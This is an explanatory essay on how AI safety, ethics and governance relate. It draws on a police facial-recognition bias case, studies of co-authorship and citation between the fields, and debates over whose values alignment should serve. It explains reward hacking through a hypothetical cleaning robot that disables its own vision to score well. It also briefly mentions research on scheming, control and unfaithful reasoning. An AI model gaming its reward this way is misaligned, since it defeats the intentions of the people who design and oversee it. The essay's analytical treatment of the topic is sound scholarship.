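# AI safety, ethics and governance: how the fields relate and how affected people are involved

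## What are AI safety, AI ethics and AI governance, and where did they come from?

AI safety, AI ethics and AI governance are overlapping fields concerned with the harm artificial intelligence can do and the rules for building and using it. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. It has historically centred on failures of control, robustness and alignment in advanced systems, where a capable machine does something its designers did not want. AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI systems, and it has centred on fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms of systems already in use. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that govern how organisations build and use AI, along with the study of those rules. People in these fields mostly work separately, and they disagree about whether they should join forces. Part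 of that disagreement is about terminology, especially the word "safety".

### One problem from each field

A typical safety problem starts with a badly chosen goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that cleans an office. It learns by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. If the designers reward the robot when it finds no mess, it can earn the reward by cleaning, but also by disabling its own vision or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. Researchers call this reward hacking. The robot maximises the score the designers wrote down, but that score is a poor measure of what they wanted.

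One example of an ethics problem is the face-recognition software that British police use to compare images from street cameras, phones and doorbells with about 19 million custody photographs. The government's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory reports that, at the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. The tests also found that in some circumstances it was more likely to return the wrong people from certain demographic groups. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives the laboratory's rates of false matches at a lower accuracy setting: 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. A good average can hide differences this large, which put people in the groups with more false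 matches at greater risk of being investigated by mistake.

Governance begins with the question of who has to do something about it. The software lists a face as a possible match when its similarity score passes a threshold that somebody has to set. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the police raised the threshold after the laboratory reported the bias. Raising it reduced both false and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables of the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold again later that month after operational users complained. No statute dictated either decision. The Home Office has since announced plans for a law to fill the gap. Under the plans described in Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, forces would have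 to show independent test evidence that their software does not discriminate by age, gender or race, and a new oversight body could pause deployments. The law is still a proposal, and audits so far have depended on the forces' consent, as *Facial recognition in policing*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, makes clear about the five forces the regulator has examined.

### Some basic terms

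A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, pays for, regulates or is affected by an AI system. In the police case, stakeholders include the officers, the Home Office, the regulators and Cognitec, which supplies the algorithm. They also include everyone whose photograph is in the database. These are affected people, meaning people whose lives the system can change although they neither use it nor chose it. Inspectors found that some of the photographs were still searchable even though police should have deleted them under their own retention rules.

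A sociotechnical approach treats a system's safety as a property of the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. A trained operator looks at each match from the police software, and an investigator is supposed to find corroborating evidence, so a false match does damage only if those checks fail. Yet the inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting, and nearly two-thirds of the users the Home Office surveyed could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. The inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to a wrongful arrest. Knowing the algorithm's error rate in a laboratory would not be enough to establish this, because whether a false match leads to a wrongful arrest also depends on what officers do with it.

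Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or follow the principles that people intend for it. The cleaning robot that disables its vision is misaligned with its designers. Safety and ethics researchers use the word differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025) say in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice, which requires first asking whose values and interests the goal represents. A police search tool could do exactly what the police want and still be unacceptable to the people it misidentifies.

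### Where the fields came from

Worry about machines escaping human control is about as old as computing. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces it to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Wiener warned that as machines became more capable, the danger of their dominating humans came closer. Two later writers did more to shape AI safety in its present form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could turn out so well or so badly that research on aligning it had to come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would lead to human extinction. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways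 to do good, whose members made preventing human extinction a moral priority.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this philosophical concern into a programme for machine learning researchers. Its authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, deliberately set superintelligence aside. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that arises because people designed a system badly, and they thought one could discuss these productively without extreme scenarios. They sorted five problems by where the design goes wrong:

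| What goes wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| The designers specify the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that way is faster |
| The designers specify the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disables its vision so that it finds no mess |
| The right objective is too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Must treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper without asking every time |
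| The system learns badly | Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The system learns badly | Distributional shift | Applies habits from an office on a factory floor |

The vase example shows why these are research problems and not just careless mistakes. Designers can penalise the robot for breaking a vase, but they cannot list everything in a building that it might break. They could instead penalise change in general, by subtracting from the reward a measure of the distance *d*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s*<sub>0</sub>) between the present state of the room, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and its initial state, *s*<sub>0</sub>. The robot would then have a reason to prevent all change, including changes that people make. A subtler version compares the room with how it would be if the robot had stayed passive. But passivity is hard to define, because a robot that goes limp while carrying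 a heavy box could cause harm.

AI ethics has different origins. Roytburg and Miller trace it to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. It also grew out of tests of products already on sale. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female, using photographs balanced by gender and skin type. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women at rates of up to 34.7%, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. (The British police software performs a different task, identification.) Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one benchmark researchers had been using and 86.2% of another, so a system could score well on them and still fail many darker-skinned users.

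*Gender Shades* appeared in the proceedings of the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, in February 2018. The conference, now called FAccT, became one of the field's main venues, alongside the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which began the same year.

AI governance has no single founding text. Some of its proposals, such as licensing models according to how much computing power is used to train them, come from safety researchers. Ethics researchers contributed its concern with auditing and with who is responsible for harm. Much of the rest is older law that lawyers and regulators now apply to AI. British police forces, for instance, had duties under equality and data protection law before anyone drafted a statute on facial recognition.

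In July 2023 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to journalists who asked her about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In a post whose opening OODA Loop reproduced, she called the framing ahistorical and argued that a schism can only occur in something that was once whole. She seems to be right about the origins, since even Roytburg and Miller, who do use the word, give the fields separate histories. If she is, anyone who wants a single field would have to build it for the first time. The separation was never complete, however. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe "two overlapping communities" whose tensions became widely visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems and some critics replied that its letter neglected harms the industry was already causing.

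### The disputed boundary of safety

How far apart the fields look depends partly on how safety is defined, and there is no agreed definition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety broadly, as the property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, use a much narrower definition because they think it governs what AI companies act on. Their definition covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They criticize this scope, arguing that it leaves out racial harm.

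The choice of definition affects paper counts. Under their definition, Silva and Oduro count 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, although safety grew faster and overtook ethics in the final year. Roytburg and Miller, whose safety category also includes robustness and explainability, count 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers over roughly the same period, plus 609 that mix both. The two studies also cover somewhat different conferences and sort papers by different methods, so the definition does not account for the whole difference.

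Policymakers disagree in the same way. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination among the harms that a safe system should avoid, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed mainly at preventing mass casualties and very large financial damage, which the governor later vetoed. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough to let groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. This helps build coalitions, but it also lets people who want different things believe that they have agreed.

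In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition they call the Safety Conception: a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI. Work on bias, privacy or misinformation then qualifies on the same terms as work on bioterrorism or machines that escape human control. They suspect that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but two habits of the field conflict with it.

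One habit is to define AI safety by catastrophic risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers whose main stated reason for existing is that powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. They also cite an influential agenda that defines the field as research to make machine learning more beneficial, then adds an emphasis on long-term and extreme risks. The other habit is to see AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and recommends ways to reduce them. This view can be inclusive, and some of its advocates hope it will unite safety with ethics. But if work must use engineering methods to count as AI safety, then Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence and proposals for licensing don't count.

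Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept would be best to have, not how people use the word. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common and whether adopting it would reduce harm. Their case on explanation is strong. They note that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and that much technical work applies equally to both. Silva and Oduro's figures fit this well. Even under their narrow definition, 72% of safety papers concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) or alignment training. Only 28 papers deal mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, though the count leaves out preprints and company reports, where some of that work appears.

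Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is weaker. They compare a community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction with communities that favour catastrophic risks or engineering methods, and they conclude that the first would prevent more harm. Setting up the comparison this way almost guarantees that conclusion. Whether a broader definition of AI safety would lead actual funders and researchers to rank projects so impartially is an empirical question, and other writers warn that broadening the term has drawbacks. In response to the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that such work would lose its automatic priority but keep its place if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it would not, so their response is unlikely to reassure people who think it would.

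Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of safety does not cover all of ethics. It excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, justice for people whom a system has already harmed, and the value of an explanation for its own sake, because none of these is chiefly about reducing harm. They recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, that funders support safety work that doesn't mention catastrophe, and that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

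## How separate are the safety and ethics research communities?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume in their recommendations that people who study social harms and people who study catastrophic ones mostly work apart. Two studies have tried to measure this separation. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at whether researchers in each field discuss the other. Both report a wide divide, but their data support a more modest claim. Researchers tend to collaborate within their own field, and very few papers discuss how the fields relate. However, about half of the researchers who publish repeatedly have some work that touches both subjects, and open hostility is rare in print.

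### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept any that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, this filter caught most of the relevant ones, but it had false positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and judge whether the paper was mainly about either subject. This cut the set from 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

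Roytburg and Miller used the model only to decide whether a paper belonged in the study. To label the papers, they used the keywords, dividing the number of safety matches by the number of all matches. A score of 1 makes a paper "pure" safety, a score of 0 makes it pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. They scored authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. A single word can change a label. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", so a paper on racial bias that also mentions validation counts as mixed.

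Roytburg and Miller's main result is about homophily, which here means the share of co-authorship links that join members of the same group. They left out authors with only one paper in the collection, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. Overall homophily among those who remained was 83.1%. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers.

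It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both group figures. The reason is that a cross-field link counts once in the overall total but lowers the figures for both groups. Suppose there are 100 cross-field links. These make up the 26.5% of safety researchers' links that leave the field, so there must be about 277 links between safety researchers. The same reasoning gives about 214 links between ethics researchers. Overall homophily is then:

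(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The network has 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If they chose co-authors without regard to field, about 50% of links would join members of the same group. The observed 83.1% is roughly two-thirds of the way from that baseline to complete separation.

However, 51% of the authors in the network are mixed, and the homophily calculation allows only two groups. At least some mixed authors must therefore have been counted as safety or ethics researchers, perhaps according to whether their score is above or below one half. If they had all been left out, homophily would be 100%, because a pure safety author has only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author has only pure ethics papers, so the two can never be co-authors. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they assigned mixed authors. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations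 between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which doesn't fit their own definitions.

The scoring also builds in some homophily, because a co-written paper counts towards each co-author's score. Suppose every author writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author gets the label of the majority. Nobody in this example prefers their own field. But if two authors wrote one of their three papers together, each has a 3/4 chance of getting the same label as that paper, so the chance that their labels match is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%. The right baseline for the real network is therefore probably above 50%, but calculating it requires knowing how Roytburg and Miller sorted the mixed authors. Their significance tests do not correct for this, because they shuffle labels among the authors, which breaks the connection between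 a label and the papers that produced it.

A second network in the same study largely avoids this difficulty. Two papers are linked if they share an author, and each is labelled by its own keywords. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, compared with the roughly 52% that the group figures imply under random mixing. For safety papers it is only 46.5%, so more than half of their links lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figures to a few authors who write in both fields and so link many papers. That may well be true, since one person with ten papers creates 45 links. But an author figure inflated by the scoring would also explain the difference.

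Only about 9% of people with one paper are mixed, compared with 51% of those with two or more. People who keep publishing on these subjects often cross between the fields at some point. But one stray keyword in a long career is enough to classify someone as mixed, so the 51% surely includes many people who would say they belong to one field.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate researchers. Co-authors are one step apart, and people who share a co-author are two steps apart. Of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

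| Maximum number of steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher than another ethics researcher, because safety researchers are more closely connected to each other than ethics researchers are. Within seven steps, the chance of reaching someone in the other field is only one percentage point below the average for reaching someone in the same field, and the difference is not statistically significant. So the extra distance between the fields is small.

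The weakest part of Roytburg and Miller's study is its claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They found that the best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the general structure of the network, in which some people have far more co-authors than others.

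Roytburg and Miller also reported that the paths collapsed much faster than chance would predict when they removed the best-connected authors, but their results do not support this. Removing 200 authors reduced the share of paths that run through the top 5% from 88.1% to 50.8%, compared with a drop from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels. Their better evidence is that homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors, so prolific people do seem to do much to connect the fields.

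AI safety research also appears to rely on a few people to connect its researchers. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, maps the network of 1,815 people who wrote 200 safety papers. Fewer than 10% of them had several affiliations, but this group made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. The students chose the papers by hand and published the map to get corrections, and some readers told them that 200 papers was too few. If the pattern holds up, a network's dependence on a few people is weak evidence about whether it contains one field or two.

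A larger limitation, which Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, is that co-authorship does not measure influence. A safety researcher can read ethics papers and borrow their methods without writing one with an ethics researcher. Citations would capture some of this influence. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) used citations to compare work on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, with work on the metrics that researchers use to evaluate generated output. Papers on reward models mostly cited each other and drew heavily on machine learning conferences, while papers on evaluation cited evaluation work from several research areas. Both groups build tools that judge the quality of output, so a gap can evidently form even between fields that do similar technical work. A gap between safety and ethics research is therefore poor evidence, on its own,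 of a conflict over values.

### Whether each field discusses the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what AI safety and AI ethics researchers write about each other's fields. They collected 3,555 papers that roughly represent the two fields. In the revised version of their study, from October 2026, they used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score each paper on two scales. Engagement measures how directly the authors discuss the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields, and integration measures how far they combine the concerns of both.

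| Score | Engagement | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The authors never discuss the other field as a field | They work entirely within one field, or treat the other only as an opponent |
| 2 | They name or cite it in passing | They use topics or techniques from both fields without connecting the fields' concerns |
| 3 | Its positions, or the tensions between the fields, are a major thread | They argue explicitly that the fields' concerns are connected |
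| 4 | Its positions, or the relationship between the fields, are the central topic | They build a joint definition, method or proposal that serves both fields |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 1 and 2 as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high. This gives four combinations, which they call modes of engagement. The results cover 3,536 papers and exclude 19 that had no full text online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All papers |
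|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

In compartmentalized coexistence, researchers bring the other field's concerns into their work without discussing its arguments. In critical bridging, they also discuss those arguments. In radical confrontation, they reject how the other field frames the problem. For instance, some ethics researchers argue that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

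These numbers depend on the judgement of a language model, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often the two sets of scores agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At first kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, which they call substantial agreement. But only the first pair of figures measures agreement between independent judgements. The second pair shows that they often found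 the model's reasons convincing, which is weaker evidence that its scores were right.

The check also covered the rare modes much better than disengagement. The 272 papers included all 172 that the model had first placed in a rare mode, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it had labelled disengaged. Even if all 100 labels had been correct, it would not be surprising if 3% of the rest were wrong. That would mean about 100 papers were missing from the three rare modes, which contain 163. The broad finding would hold, since disengagement would still account for over 90% of papers, but the exact sizes of the small groups are much less certain.

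Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 60% of safety papers never refer to ethics, while 75% of ethics papers never refer to safety. Among papers that do refer to the other field, ethics papers more often attack it, with 5.5% classed as radical confrontation, compared with 0.9% of safety papers. Safety researchers who go beyond a passing mention more often add ethical concerns to their own without taking up the arguments behind them, although this difference is not statistically significant when only papers that refer to the other field are compared.

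The asymmetry is real but rests on only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers that fall under radical confrontation. More than 98% of ethics papers contain no such attack. People who know the fields mainly through their public arguments would probably expect far more attacks. Some of the conflict may happen elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that formal papers may not reflect what people write on social media or on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two forums that safety researchers use.

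### Which problems the fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also mapped the risks and remedies that each field studies, some of which belong almost entirely to one field. In their collection, only ethics researchers wrote about racial disparities, facial recognition, people's inability to challenge automated decisions, and participatory methods, in which affected people help shape a system. Only safety researchers wrote about catastrophic risk, agents that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

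In other areas both fields work on the same problem but want to know different things about it:

| Shared problem | What ethics researchers tend to ask | What safety researchers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see how a system reaches its decisions | Does the person affected get an explanation they can use? | Can developers understand, monitor and control what happens inside the model? |
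| Benchmarks are unreliable | Do they measure fair outcomes? | Do they detect poor performance, misuse and dangerous capabilities? |
| Data changes after training | Does a fair system stay fair? | Does performance get worse? |
| The origins of training data are unclear | Who is accountable, and does the data include stolen or abusive material? | How does the data affect what the model can do and what it memorises? |
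| Governance is weak | Who is liable for harm? | Is the system robust and reliable throughout its life? |

The boundary between shared and separate problems is less firm than these lists suggest, because different vocabulary can make two groups' work look further apart than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the separate topics partly by looking for words that appear in one set of papers and rarely in the other. Under that test, errors on unfamiliar data ("out-of-distribution" errors) count as a safety concern. But ethics researchers study the closely related problem of how a change in the data affects fairness, and the study lists changing data among the shared problems. Machine unlearning, or making a model forget something it has learned, appears both as a method exclusive to safety and as a shared one.

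The two fields engage most directly on human values, which is also where they have some of their sharpest disagreements. About 30% of papers in each of the critical bridging and radical confrontation groups deal with moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging researchers typically use a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to study whose values a system should follow. Researchers in the radical confrontation group doubt that people's conflicting values can be combined into a single target.

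Technical work shows the opposite pattern. About 20% of disengaged papers deal with making systems robust, for example against deliberate attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones do. Researchers who engage with the other field mostly write about values and governance. They mention discrimination as a danger more often than disengaged authors do. They also seem less likely to work on methods for reducing it, but this difference could be due to chance.

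Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think evaluation offers the largest opportunity for joint work. Roughly three-quarters of the papers in the three rare modes, from both fields, discuss what evidence a claim about safety needs. Researchers in both fields also complain that some tests do not measure what their makers claim. Ethics researchers say that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a negation.

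Three other suggestions concern who should have access to powerful models, how many AI systems behave together, and how the public can oversee companies racing each other. A further one, on conflicts between safeguards, belongs with the question of whether studying a model alone can make it safe. Public oversight comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers by safety researchers but in only one of the 21 by ethics researchers. Ethics researchers do care about it, but in this collection they more often raise it while attacking the safety field, as they do in seven of their 26 confrontational papers.

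The fields may also be moving closer together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of the papers year by year and found that the two sets became more similar, mostly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may explain part of this by making researchers' prose sound alike.

### Does silence mean refusal?

Some researchers may not mention another field because they have decided to stay away from it. Others don't know its work, or are studying a question it has no bearing on. The 95.4% figure includes all of these cases, although "disengagement" suggests only the first. A researcher measuring bias in a hiring tool, for example, has little reason to discuss whether a future system might escape human control.

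The scoring rules make the figure higher than many readers would expect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the model not to count using the other field's topics or methods as engagement. An ethics paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers study closely, could still get the lowest engagement score unless it discussed the safety field's positions or how the two fields relate. This is a reasonable way to find papers about the divide, but it doesn't measure well whether researchers learn from each other.

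Disengaged papers overlap a good deal with the other field. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted risks and remedies into categories for each field, 17% of the categories in disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those in disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list. Many of the authors also cite or name the other field in passing. This fits with Roytburg and Miller's large group of mixed authors, since people can work on subjects from both fields without writing about how the fields relate.

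It is also hard to know whether 95.4% is unusually high, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not run the same test on two fields with good relations. Most research papers answer narrow questions, so perhaps only a few per cent of the papers in any two neighbouring fields discuss how the fields relate.

A lack of contact between two groups matters more when they are working on the same problem, because each may miss results it could use. A better test would take only papers on a shared problem, such as explaining a model's decisions, and check whether they cite relevant work from the other field. If they rarely did, that would be good evidence of a harmful divide, though it wouldn't show whether the cause was hostility, ignorance or the way universities and funders organise research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more bridging between the fields, but they accept that it could sometimes weaken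 efforts to govern AI, in which case confrontation or even disengagement might be better.

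## Can alignment be solved without deciding whose values count?

Safety and ethics researchers disagree about how to divide the work on human values. Alignment raises the technical question of how to make an AI system reliably follow a goal or principle, and the normative question of which goal or principle it should follow. Some safety researchers think engineers can work on the technical question and leave the normative one to others. Critics reply that engineers take a position on values whenever they choose a training method, often without noticing.

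Some alignment problems, such as stopping a system from lying to the person in charge of it, can be worked on without deciding whose values count. This approach works badly when a system has to learn from many people who disagree. The standard method for training chatbots on human judgements includes a rule for settling disagreements, and no amount of data can show whether that rule is fair.

### The case for separating the questions

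Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrow definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He wrote that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Under this definition, working out what the operator ought to want is a separate problem.

Christiano defines alignment by the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Suppose a system buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this system as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wants, whatever that turned out to be. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, the system would have to aim at the specific thing the operator wants, oranges, so buying apples would be a failure of alignment. Christiano likewise accepts that an aligned AI can make moral mistakes,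 as a well-meaning human assistant can.

One argument for defining alignment so narrowly is division of labour. Christiano thought a broader definition would be defensible, but he expected it to bring in problems that are much less urgent and need entirely different techniques. In a talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, he likewise treated alignment as one part of a larger project of making AI go well. Specialists in other fields often divide work this way. For example, an engineer can make a voting machine accurate without deciding who should win the election. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see practical benefits too, since researchers who set aside divisive moral debates can form broader coalitions and may protect their funding from political fights. But they warn that problems that fall between specialties can then go unstudied.

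Another argument is that people have never agreed on a moral theory, so if a safe system required one, nobody could build it. A technique that works for many different goals also avoids committing its users to its inventors' moral opinions. On this view, engineers show some respect for everyone else by staying out of moral questions.

Christiano did not claim that the separation was complete. He admitted that "what the operator wants" is an unclear idea and said that clarifying it was part of the alignment problem. Yet he also listed "understanding what humans want" among the problems to be kept distinct from alignment. These statements are compatible if engineers need only a general account of what wanting is and can leave the system to find out what a particular person wants. But even a general account requires some hard choices.

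### One request, six possible targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six things that a system could align with. He mostly discusses them for the simple case of one person with one AI agent. To see how they differ, suppose a man inherits a house and tells an AI agent to sell it as quickly as possible.

| Target | What the agent does | Gabriel's main objection |
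|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Accepts an offer of half the market price, because it arrived within the hour | Following words literally can defeat their purpose |
| Expressed intentions | Finds a buyer at a fair price within a few weeks | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Lets every offer lapse, because the man has turned down good offers for a year | People's behaviour also reflects addiction, malice and low expectations |
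| Informed preferences | Waits a year, because a new station that the man hasn't heard about will raise the price | A rational, well-informed person can still want to harm himself or others |
| Interests | Urges him to move in, because he is lonely and his friends live nearby | What is good for one person may wrong another |
| Values | Tells buyers about the subsidence that he hoped to hide | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

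"What the operator wants" could plausibly mean the operator's intentions, revealed preferences or informed preferences, and each leads to a different outcome for the house. The agent's builder has to choose between them or combine them. That decision is partly moral, because it depends on how far to trust people's own judgement of their lives.

Observing people more closely would not settle it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that AI researchers commonly infer what people want by assuming they are roughly rational. In the most common version, the probability that a person makes choice *c* is

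*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(β*U*(*c*))

Here *U*(*c*) is how much the person expects to value the result, and β measures how rational the person is. When β is zero, choices are random. As β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. But if we reverse the signs of both β and *U*, the formula predicts the same choices, so the data fit a person who tends to choose what he likes just as well as a person who tends to choose what he hates.

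Everyone rejects the second explanation as absurd, but other cases are harder. A man who gambles every weekend may be doing what he most enjoys, or he may be making a mistake he would like help avoiding. To learn his preferences from his behaviour, researchers must first decide which of his choices count as mistakes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single score can represent what matters to a person. People often work out their preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, and some values can't be traded off at a fixed rate. The man with the house might not know how much money would make up for letting it leave the family, but a system that learns one number for each outcome will assign an amount anyway.

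Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, expressed as principles that combine the other targets. Such principles could let people direct a system as they like unless doing so would harm someone else. The agent would then follow the man's wishes about price and timing but refuse to hide the subsidence.

### Do training methods favour some values?

Gabriel uses the term "simple thesis" for the view that engineers can solve the technical problem first and let people load whatever values they like later. He agrees that AI should be compatible with a wide range of values but doubts this will happen automatically. In reinforcement learning, a system is trained to maximise a total reward. This resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the most happiness overall. It fits less well with individual rights, which forbid some actions even when they would increase the total.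 Designers could subtract a penalty whenever a system violates a right, but a big enough gain elsewhere would outweigh any fixed penalty. They could instead impose strict constraints, but Gabriel notes that they would have to specify these fully in advance and that systems tend to satisfy them only approximately.

Designers also cannot avoid the normative question by having a system learn morality from examples. They would still have to decide whose conduct it should learn from, and whether to include people who are cruel or fanatical. Even if the data included everyone's behaviour, the system would learn what people do, and people can be wrong about what they ought to do.

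Gabriel's argument about reward is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2020. Developers can now write principles in ordinary language and train a language model to follow them, as in Constitutional AI. This makes it much easier to give a system a rule that doesn't involve maximising a total, but someone still has to decide what the rule requires in each case.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how much freedom this leaves to annotators, the people who compare a model's responses and choose the better one. For example, an annotator whose priority is reducing a patient's anxiety may choose a different response from one with other priorities. The paper compares annotators to judges, who also have to apply abstract principles that conflict. But hardly anyone scrutinises how annotators use this discretion, and the paper warns of "alignment-washing", in which a list of good principles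 gives a false impression that a system is ethical.

### How preference learning counts votes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback offers the clearest example of a value choice inside a technical method. Annotators see pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to give every response *a* a score *u*(*a*), so that the scores predict the choices according to this formula:

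*P*(*a* preferred to *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*)))

Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The formula treats all the choices as if they came from one slightly inconsistent person, but they come from many people, and the reward model receives no information about who made which choice.

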